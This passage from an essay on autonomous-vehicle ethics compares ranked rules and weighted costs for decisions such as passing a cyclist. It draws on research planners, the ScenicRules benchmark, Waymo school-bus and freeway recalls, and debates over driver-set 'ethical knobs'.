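For some rules, the strictness is intended. On a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, a planner that ranks the limit above traffic flow will keep to 65 even if it holds up everyone behind. Wongpiromsarn notes that both keeping to the limit and matching the traffic may increase the risk of an accident. If so, the remedy is to rank accident risk above the speed limit and require evidence of that risk, as the EU expert group would. If convenience could outweigh the limit, the car could break the law whenever the gain was large enough.

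Clearance and lane keeping are both partly about safety, and both rules can be violated to different degrees. A region that thinks an extra centimetre of clearance doesn't justify driving half a metre over the line can give the two rules equal rank and merge them. It then has to decide how many centimetres over the line each extra centimetre of clearance justifies.

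## Weighing risks with numbers instead of ranks

Merging two rules of equal rank, such as clearance and lane keeping, already means giving them weights. A planner can weight everything the car affects in the same way and choose the trajectory with the best total. Safety then usually has a much larger weight than comfort, but it doesn't rank above it.

To compare danger with delay, the planner needs a number for danger. This is usually risk, the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. A 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.2 is as bad as a 0.4% chance of one with harm 0.5, because both have a risk of 0.002.

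### Sharing risk among road users

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates this number for every road user on every candidate trajectory. The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts where other people will go. The harm, from 0 to 1, comes from a formula fitted to US crash data. The formula uses the speeds and masses of both parties and the angle and point of impact, but not age or gender. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles.

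The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It uses a trajectory above that maximum only if no other option exists. In one illustration, overtaking some cyclists exceeds the maximum, so the car stays behind them. The planner then scores the remaining trajectories for progress, comfort and risk, and the risk score has four parts:

- Total risk is the average risk across all road users.
- Equality is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
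- The worst-off part is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility is a discount on the risk of people who create danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100%, so nobody's risk drops out entirely.

The researchers ran the planner with equal weights on 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risks were similar under both planners, but other people's were lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. However, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in crashes was about the same under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also left out the responsibility part, because the simulated road users didn't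 react to the car.

With equal weights, the equality part can make the planner choose a trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the passenger's risk is 1 and the cyclist's is 4, in some small unit. The average is 2.5 and the difference is 3, for a score of 5.5. On another trajectory the passenger's risk is 3 and the cyclist's is still 4, so the average is 3.5, the difference is 1 and the score is 4.5. If the worst possible harm is the same on both, the planner chooses the second trajectory because its score is lower. Keeping the weight on equality below half the weight on total risk prevents this, however many road users there are. Geisslinger and colleagues meant their equal weights only as an example and wanted all road users to agree on the real ones.

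Other researchers have since turned the first three parts of the scheme into a cost for training a driving network (*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, 2025).

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They cite a commentary's finding that some of the principles can conflict, and add that Geisslinger's planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. A car that comes out of another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

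Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this approach in 683 simulated scenarios. When the car balanced its own risk against everyone else's, its own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a car that considered only itself, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only other people had the highest overall risk because it put itself in so much danger. The percentages may not hold in real traffic, since the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and those road users didn't react to the car. The approach still suits cyclists well, because a cyclist often can't see the car about to pass.

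### Weights from people's choices

None of these planners uses weights chosen by the public. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such weights in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They asked people to choose between outcomes and worked out which weights best explained the choices, whereas the British bus project had asked people how far they agreed with statements.

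They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two who failed attention checks. Most were students aged 18 to 24, and only 8% relied mainly on a car. Each person read 24 of 30 written scenarios in which the car faced an unavoidable dilemma, and chose one of two actions or neither. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the situation, the victim's age, whether the action was legal, and environmental damage.

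Twelve scenarios involved severe injury or death, and the other 18 involved a minor injury at most. The goal function ranks these two groups strictly and uses weights only within each group. If one action falls in the less harmful group and the other doesn't, the car takes the less harmful action. Otherwise it adds up the weights for the group both actions fall in. The strict ranking came from a pilot study, and the main experiment couldn't test it because no scenario offered a choice between the two groups.

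These are the weights that Gros and colleagues fitted, with the levels of each attribute in order:

| Attribute and levels | Minor-harm scenarios | Severe-harm scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm: none, minor injury, severe injury, death | 1.09, −0.03, –, – | –, –, 0.45, −0.70 |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 | –, –, −0.99, −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility: full, partial, none, pushed into the road | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 | 0, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 |
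| Victim's age: 80 or over, 50–70, 20–49, child | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 | 0, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 |
| Car's action: legal, minor breach, moderate breach, severe breach | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 | 0, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 |
| Environmental damage: minimal, low, moderate, high | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 | 0, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 |

Only the differences within a row matter. In a minor-harm scenario, a legal action scores 1.01 more than a severe breach. If the two actions are otherwise the same, the model predicts that about 73% of people who choose one of them will choose the legal one.

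The weights also let the function trade one harm against another. Preventing a minor injury, such as a small fracture, has a weight of 1.12, slightly more than the 1.01 for avoiding a severe breach of traffic law, so the function would have the car run a red light to prevent the fracture. But the difference is smaller than the statistical error in either number, and I wouldn't want a fleet to run red lights based on that difference.

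Some of the other estimates look like noise. In the severe-harm scenarios, a minor breach counts for more than a moderate one, and harm to an adult under 50 counts for more than harm to a child. Many of the estimates were also too closely correlated for the data to separate them properly. The researchers removed or merged some, leaving about 14 per group, then tested how well the model predicted choices that weren't used to fit it.

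These smaller models picked the right action 63.8% of the time on average (57.5% to 66.6% across the five test rounds), compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among the participants probably explains part of the shortfall. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues see this as real moral disagreement and suggest fitting separate functions for groups of people with similar views. Separate functions would describe people better, but a car still has to follow one at a time.

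An engineer couldn't use the weights as they stand. The victim's age affected participants' choices, though several were uneasy about this, and the German ethics code forbids considering age in unavoidable accidents. Only 19% of participants were sure that the six attributes were enough.

The function's most serious omission for everyday driving is delay, so it gives no guidance on how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. Delay was on a list of ten attributes, but the researchers kept the five that had rated highest in earlier experiments and added environmental damage as a sixth.

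*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (2021) covers operational concerns as well as ethical ones. Its model starts from a tree of objectives, chooses a measure for each, and combines the measurements with utility functions. Gros and colleagues wanted one function for society, whereas this model lets a government, a manufacturer or a passenger adapt every part to their own ethical view and test the result in simulation.

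A utility function can also be a curve. It could assign a very small penalty to the first ten seconds behind a cyclist and a large one to the third minute, which a fixed weight per second can't do. According to *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), a utility function can be designed to promote everyone's welfare or the driver's survival. The paper proposes a set of ready-made functions for designers, owners and policymakers to choose from.

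### The weight at which the car waits

The driver's CP-net had no answer when a lorry was coming the other way and the car could either squeeze past the cyclist or wait and leave a wide gap. Weights always give an answer. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| What the car does | Chance of hitting the cyclist, per billion passes | Harm if it does | Risk, in billionths | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
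| Squeezes past now, briskly | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 seconds |
| Squeezes past now, slowly | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 2 seconds |
| Waits for the lorry, then passes with a wide gap | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 seconds |

Let each second of delay cost 1 point and each billionth of risk cost *w* points. The car takes the option with the lowest cost:

| What the car does | Cost | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
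| Squeezes past briskly | 50*w* | 2.5 | 25 | 100 |
| Squeezes past slowly | 2 + 20*w* | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| Waits | 20 + 5*w* | 20.25 | 22.5 | 30 |

The car squeezes past quickly at the lowest weight, slowly at the middle one, and waits at the highest. It switches from passing to waiting at *w* = 1.2, where 2 + 20*w* equals 20 + 5*w*.

That number is easier to judge once converted. At 1.2 seconds per billionth, the certainty of the worst possible harm counts as much as 1.2 billion seconds of delay, or about 38 years. If a city thinks a cyclist's life is worth more than 38 years of other people's waiting, it should choose a higher weight, and the car will wait. People may dislike comparing a life with waiting time, but any planner that weighs delay against risk makes that comparison, even if no one has done the conversion.

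The weight also determines how long the car will wait. At *w* = 2, it accepts a delay of up to 32 seconds and squeezes past if the wait would be longer. A long enough delay can therefore lead the car to accept some added danger. If the lorry is the first of several vehicles and the wait is 40 seconds, the car squeezes past and adds 15 billionths to the cyclist's risk. That is tiny for one pass, but over a billion passes it adds up to 15 cases of the worst possible harm.

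The result is also sensitive to the risk estimates. If the software estimates the risk of the slow squeeze at 10 billionths when it is really 20, a car with *w* = 2 will squeeze past when it should have waited 20 seconds. Engineers can't easily check such estimates because they concern events that almost never happen.

A driver who can change the weight on time can reduce the cyclist's protection without changing the weight on risk, because doubling the weight on time has the same effect as halving *w*. A driver in a hurry could make a car that waits at *w* = 2 squeeze past instead, using a setting that might be labelled only "shorter trips".

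### When weights behave like ranks

If a car strictly ranks the risk to a cyclist above delay, it will wait behind the cyclist however much the driver values time. It would also wait an hour to reduce the risk by one billionth. Since staying well behind is presumably safer than any pass, it might never pass. Geisslinger and colleagues note that driving always carries some risk and that a robot unwilling to accept any would freeze. A ranking therefore needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and choosing one means judging how much danger to accept in exchange for mobility.

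Engineers often try to get a ranking out of weights by making the higher ones very large. This works when the lower values can't add up to much, as with the numbered intervals in the single score of Halder and colleagues. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, include an optional penalty of 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian. Their software keeps the reward it learns from human raters between −3 and 3, so the raters' preferences can't outweigh the penalty. (They had only two raters, who judged nothing but collision dilemmas, so the example is useful for the mechanism and not for the preferences.)

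*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves that when costs can vary continuously, no fixed set of weights guarantees the same choice as a strict ranking. In the cyclist example, any *w* above 1.2 makes the car wait 20 seconds, as the ranking would. If the wait is five minutes, *w* has to be almost 20, and a longer wait or a smaller difference in risk would require an even higher *w*.

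In a single situation, though, finite weights can be enough to produce the same trajectory as planning level by level. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a given set of weights does this. MPC, or model predictive control, means planning a few seconds ahead and replanning many times a second. Under some conditions, the software can also calculate weights that pass the test, along with a safety margin.

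The form of the penalty can determine whether the car keeps the cyclist's full minimum gap. Suppose each centimetre the car intrudes on that gap improves the rest of its score by 2 points. If the penalty is 3 points per centimetre, any intrusion lowers the total score, so the car keeps the full gap. If the penalty is 3 times the square of the intrusion in centimetres, a small intrusion gains more points than it loses, and the car scores best by intruding a third of a centimetre. Multiplying the weight by 100 reduces the intrusion to a three-hundredth of a centimetre, but no finite weight brings it to zero. The same research group's earlier planner, with its four tiers of squared penalties, has this problem whenever keeping a rule lowers the rest of the car's score.

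Their results also count against the usual practice of spacing the weights far apart, at 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort. The researchers could calibrate weights for eleven kinds of scenario, and in nine of them the weights were nearly equal, at 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. Where the test did restrict the weights, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, relative to 1 for the car's general performance, and the usual method gave it 10. The planner could therefore depart from the ranking because comfort, the lowest tier, had too little weight, and a larger weight on safety wouldn't have helped.

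But a valid set of weights typically stopped reproducing the ranking by the next time the researchers checked, with a median lifetime of one sampling interval. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest planning with weights, monitoring the result and returning to level-by-level planning when something looks wrong. So far, their monitor catches only some of the failures.

The theory also assumes that the car could follow any blend of two possible trajectories. This is approximately true for small adjustments to a pass, but not for the choice between passing before the lorry and passing after it, since a trajectory halfway between the two might hit the lorry. The test can therefore help decide how much room to leave during a pass, but not whether to pass now or wait.

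### Decisions that suit each method

Weights suit decisions that trade a little of one thing for a little of another, such as how fast to pass when there is plenty of room, how hard to brake to save a few seconds, or how long to wait for a slightly wider gap. A strict ranking handles these decisions badly, as the example of the extra centimetre of clearance showed.

Ranks and fixed limits suit rules that no amount of convenience should override, such as stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing. They also suit cases where people agree on which of two values matters more but not on how much of one to give up for the other. All participants in the Dutch study said that a car should always consider physical harm, but they agreed far less about what it should choose in particular scenarios. A city could act on the agreement about physical harm without first settling those scenarios.

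When a car passes a cyclist, it makes sense to apply limits first and weights afterwards, as Geisslinger and colleagues do with their maximum acceptable risk. If the car can wait, a limit of 10 billionths would rule out both ways of squeezing past in the example, whatever the driver's setting for time. The car would then use the weights only to choose among passes below the limit. The cyclist's risk should still have a weight, because a limit alone treats a risk of 9 billionths the same as a risk of 1 billionth.

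## Testing the result and watching it in traffic

Even with carefully chosen limits and weights, a car can drive in a way nobody intended. Engineers can look for the cause with four checks, starting with the preference model and ending in real traffic. The examples below are for a city that wants cars to wait behind a cyclist unless they can pass with a wide gap.

| Check | Example of failure |
| --- | --- |
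| Is the model consistent? | It ranks waiting above passing, and also passing above waiting |
| Does the planner obey the model in simulation? | The model ranks waiting first, but the simulated car squeezes past |
| Do people agree with the resulting choices? | The simulated car waits, but residents who watch it think it should have passed |
| Does behavior on the road match? | The car waits in every simulation but squeezes past real cyclists |

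Skipping a check makes the later ones harder to interpret. If a car passes a real cyclist too closely, the cause could be anything from a contradictory rule to a dirty camera.

### Contradictions on paper

When several bodies write parts of one model, the parts can contradict each other. Suppose a national body ranks clearance above lane keeping, a region ranks lane keeping above avoiding blockage, and a manufacturer ranks avoiding blockage above clearance. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a loop. In a rulebook, a loop makes all three rules equal in rank, so nobody gets the priority they asked for. Software can find such loops before anyone runs a simulation. It can also list the pairs of rules that have no ranking between them, so that a programmer doesn't end up ranking them by accident.

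A model can pass this consistency check and still be wrong, for example if it always ranks narrow gaps above wide ones. The German red-light formula also contained no contradiction, but it allowed a car to stay at the line and block an emergency vehicle.

### Does the planner follow the ranking?

The February 2026 benchmark *ScenicRules* tests driving software against a rulebook in simulation. Its 19 rules could form more than 10^35 orders, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety come first, then rules about staying on the correct part of the road, then rules that make traffic safer and smoother. Being predictable to others and taking precautions against future dangers come next, and progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can change the order, for example to put progress above the road rules for an ambulance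 on duty.

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, such as a turn or a lane change with two other vehicles nearby. Half of them also include a pedestrian. The researchers chose the 200 from 4,848 possible combinations so that every combination they left out resembles one they kept. Another 27 scenarios recreate near-accidents from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

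Each driving system ran every scenario 30 times. The test software varied details such as speed and braking force, and used earlier results to search for values that would cause a violation. The results therefore show how easily engineers can find failures, not how often those failures would happen in traffic.

Every broken rule adds a penalty of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, so one broken rule always outweighs all the lower ones together. The researchers scaled the total so that 0 means no violations and 1 means that the car broke every rule. They tested a rule-based planner that follows a set path and a network trained by reinforcement learning:

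| Scenarios | Rule-based: average score | Rule-based: runs with a violation | Learned: average score | Learned: runs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 76.6% | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 86.4% | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 99.3% | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 98.0% | 0.105 | 92.7% |

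The rule-based planner did better in common scenarios and much worse in near-accidents, so its record in ordinary traffic would have been a poor guide to how it handled danger. Because neither system was designed to follow this rulebook, the scores measure how far their driving departs from the ranking, but not how well a planner can follow a ranking it was given.

The benchmark also shows why counting violations isn't enough. In one scenario, the self-driving car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run, the self-driving car hit the other car and broke the rules on collisions, clearance ahead and time to collision. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision, but left the drivable area, crossed to the wrong side of the road and left its lane. Each run broke three rules, but the collision ranks as far worse.

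If the car had no time to brake, the ranking may even have required the swerve. The score doesn't show whether it did, because it doesn't compare the car's trajectory with the best one available. To properly test whether the car followed the ranking, engineers would have to rank many candidate trajectories for the same scene and check whether any ranked above the one the planner chose.

### Do people agree with the choices?

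A planner can follow a ranking perfectly and still make choices that people reject. The rulebook in *ScenicRules* matched 80.9% of the Reasonable Crowd's choices, but because of limits in the data, the comparison left out progress and comfort, which cover most driver priorities.

To improve the agreement, the researchers adjusted the ranking separately for each of the 92 scenarios:

1. Start with the default order and measure how often it agrees with people.
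2. Try swapping each pair of groups, and measure the agreement again.
3. Keep the swap that helps most, and repeat until no swap helps.

They kept the top safety group in place. Agreement rose from 81% to 86% within two rounds, which was as good as trying every possible order. (With four groups left to move, there are only 24 orders to try.)

In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. Under the default rulebook, the car would change lanes to give them more room, but most participants wanted it to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The procedure corrected this by ranking predictability above clearance. That may be the wrong fix, because clearance would also have lower priority in a similar scene where the car itself had moved too close. The paper suggests changing the clearance rule, rather than its rank, to account for who caused the violation.

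The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. The rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell to 79%. Changing how the rules classify vehicles as ahead or alongside altered only 23 choices, but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 cases. A rulebook can therefore match people's choices for reasons they don't share, and it may fail to match them on untested roads.

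### Looking for clashes of values

People can judge only the situations that engineers think to show them. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose searching for situations where values clash, both during design and after the car is in use. They define a conflict as a situation where no option clearly serves the goals better than the others, given the software's assumptions about the situation.

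During design, developers search for conflicts in five steps. They begin with rough assumptions about what people value, then build a simple model of how the car and other road users interact. Software searches the model for conflicts. The developers discuss these conflicts with the people affected and use the answers to correct the assumptions and the model before searching again.

To test how a car passes cyclists, developers could start with a version that gives the cyclist's comfort very little weight. The search would then turn up passes that are legal but uncomfortable for the cyclist. When developers show cyclists these passes in different light and on different road surfaces, they may learn that cyclists also mind noise and splashed water.

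Complaints can serve the same purpose once the car is on the road. Suppose a cyclist reports that a car came too close, but the log contains only distance and speed, and both look normal. Developers could start recording the road surface and might discover that most such complaints involve wet roads. They could then change the software's model of the situation by training it to detect signs of discomfort, its available actions by disabling close passes, or its goals by giving travel time less priority.

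The proposal also limits which conflicts the car may resolve by itself. In one example, a car on a highway can trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, but the driver has set a 20% limit on extra travel time. If the software is 85% confident that the trip will exceed the limit, it asks the driver. According to AIhub, the right order of priorities can depend on the trip. On the way to an important meeting, for example, arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel.

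The paper has no experiments, and it leaves open how to tell when a car has failed to uphold a value. One suggestion is a measurable target, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A car could meet that target on easy stretches of road and still put efficiency first wherever the two values conflict.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxi recall reports provide evidence for the last check, because the company sometimes explains in them which priority went wrong. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident that prompted the agency's investigation, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed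 in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software feature that kept cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to move. Keeping out of the way is a courtesy that belongs in a community guideline, but here it overrode the clear legal duty to wait for the bus.

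The feature had existed for some time without causing this behavior, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way. Engineers therefore need to retest the ranking even after updates that don't change it.

Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority, and it filed the recall in December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint from Austin's school district about a car that drove on while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

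An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

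In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's reported six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

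### Closed freeway lanes

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after two incidents in the Bay Area. In the first, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this incident to 5 November. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets.

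NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records similar mistakes by the cars in the spring. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. The company worked on both problems and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

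*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

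### Errors of perception and errors of priority

A car can choose badly because its software misread the scene, or because it read the scene correctly but ranked the options wrongly. The second seems to have happened on a flooded road in April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. However, the fault could have been in a threshold that accepted too much risk, rather than in the ranking.

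| Incident | What happened | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car yielded to the bus, then moved because the software concluded it was blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction and priority |
| Phoenix freeway ramps, April 2026 | The car didn't recognize closure signs | Perception |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water and drove on | Priority or threshold |
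| Bay Area construction, May 2026 | Waymo gave two possible causes | Perception, priority or both |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the bus | Recognition, by a person |

Engineers can often separate the two kinds of error by replaying an incident in simulation with the scene corrected. If the planner now chooses well, the software had misread the scene. If it makes the same choice, the fault is in the ranking, limits or weights. NHTSA requested much of the evidence needed for such a test when it asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, the car's planned path, the predicted movements of other road users and a brief explanation of the decision.

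A replay can also leave an error in the car's ranking of priorities undetected. In the autumn school-bus cases, the car's prediction was wrong, and so was its ranking, because the car should stay stopped even if it really is in the bus's way. Correcting the prediction alone would have kept the car where it was, so engineers would also have to run the scene with the car truly blocking the bus to find the ranking error. Waymo's repair addressed the ranking, so a similar mistake in prediction should no longer be enough to make the car move.

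### What crash rates and incidents can show

Despite these incidents, Waymo reports in its published analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Wilkins reports that after filing the November recalls, Waymo said the data confirmed that it was making roads safer. A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars are safer overall, but weak evidence about their priorities in unusual situations, because those situations make up very few of the miles they drive.

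An invented example shows why. Suppose a fleet had 200 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, a reduction of 80%. Suppose its cars also met a certain unusual situation 3,000 times, applied the wrong priority every time, and injured somebody once in every 1,000 encounters. That error would account for three of the 200 crashes. Correcting it would improve the reduction from 80% to 80.3%, a change too small to notice.

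The lack of collisions around school buses doesn't show that the priority was harmless either. If 12 cars pass a bus without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The real figure is almost certainly far lower, but 12 passes are too few to show it.

However, a few incidents don't prove that a priority is wrong. Some result from perception errors, and sometimes breaking a rule is the right choice. *ScenicRules* describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. It also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interprets this as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But the car would have done the same if its software had classified the puddle as a hazard.

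A car can crash even when its priorities are right. Reuters mentions a separate NHTSA investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Whether a wrong priority caused that crash depends on when the car detected the child and what else it could have done.

The number of incidents also means little without knowing how often one could have occurred. Twelve citations would be much more alarming if the cars had met 100 stopped school buses than if they had met 100,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one. Comparing violations per encounter before and after each update would test a repair much better than tracking the overall crash rate.

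Repeated violations are more informative than a single incident. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May showed that the mistake was easy to reproduce, although their errors weren't independent because a fleet shares its software. If violations continue after a repair, the repair was incomplete or the problem had more than one cause.

The law was clear in most of these incidents, which helped the authorities notice them. A car that passes cyclists closely but legally gets no citation, and it may go years without hitting a cyclist. To find wrong priorities where the law is silent, a company would need to record close passes and complaints as well as crashes, and ask cyclists which passes they consider acceptable.

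## Arguments over who should set the priorities

Before a car can follow anybody's priorities when it passes a cyclist, someone has to choose:

- which features count, such as whether the car should consider a wet road or the cyclist's age
- in what order they count, such as whether a wide gap matters more than a short delay
- whose views form the community guideline, such as only the people who live on the street or also those who drive through it
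- how far the car may depart from the guideline to suit its driver

The driver, the public, the manufacturer and the legislature all have some claim to set these priorities. Most published arguments are about crashes that a car can no longer avoid, where it can only affect who gets hurt. Only some of these arguments apply to ordinary driving.

### The case for the driver

The philosopher Jason Millar uses what he calls the tunnel problem to argue that the driver should set the priorities. A child trips and falls at the entrance to a tunnel on a narrow mountain road. The car can't brake in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar compares this choice to a patient's decision about whether to have chemotherapy. Doctors leave that decision to the patient, because imposing an answer to such a personal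 question would be paternalistic. He thinks designers who decide for the driver are being paternalistic too.

In a 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Millar adds the idea of a moral proxy, a device that acts on someone's behalf in a moral question. If Google programs a car to always protect its occupant, the car is Google's proxy, even if the occupant would rather die than hit a child. Millar considers this paternalistic even when the company happens to pick what the occupant would have chosen. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, people should be free to do what they believe is right even if they sometimes get it wrong.

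A weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while the driver in the tunnel problem also decides whether the child lives. Millar's argument therefore works well for drivers who want to take a risk themselves, like the very old driver in his example who would always sacrifice herself for a child, but badly for drivers who want to put the risk on someone else. This second group includes drivers who want to pass cyclists closely, since the cyclist bears nearly all the danger.

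Millar thinks designers should ask drivers only about choices that are serious enough, much as doctors need explicit consent only for some treatments. Somebody other than the driver then has to decide which choices are serious.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines what driver choice would mean in law, using a hypothetical control with three settings for unavoidable accidents. In altruistic mode the car puts other people's lives first, in egoistic mode it puts its passengers first, and in impartial mode it counts everyone equally and minimizes deaths. A passenger could change the setting for a particular trip, for example when traveling with a child.

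Suppose the car can either stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. A human driver who stayed on course could plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger. A programmer who wrote that choice into the software was never in danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would accept it. With the knob, the passenger, whose life is at risk, makes the choice, so the defence may apply again. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting, which puts the passenger first.

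The knob gives a passenger less freedom than a human driver has. Suppose the passenger is safe either way, and the car can stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill one passer-by. The law might excuse a human driver who failed to swerve, because it condemns killing more than letting people die. Someone who chose a setting days earlier can't claim merely to have let people die. In this case, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimize deaths whatever the setting.

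Since a real car can only estimate the probability of each death, they also describe a continuous knob. It gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the rest. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the option with the lower result. With a weight of 0.6 on the passenger, a 50% chance of killing the passenger by swerving scores 0.30, and a 90% chance of killing the other person by staying on course scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If staying on course had a 70% chance of killing the other person, it would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

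The same formula gives the highest risk to its passenger that the car would accept to avoid certainly killing someone else:

| Weight on the passenger's life | Value relative to the other person's life | Highest risk the car accepts for its passenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Equal | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

On the knob's last setting, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence of necessity would cover this. Their proposal is built around the driver's choice, but it leaves each legal system to limit that choice by setting a threshold for "acceptable selfishness". If the knob could be turned past that threshold, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger.

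The knob's legal advantage mostly disappears in ordinary driving, because the necessity defense requires a present danger of serious bodily harm. Being late for work doesn't qualify, so a driver who set the car to squeeze past cyclists would have to defend that choice on other grounds.

### When everyone protects themselves

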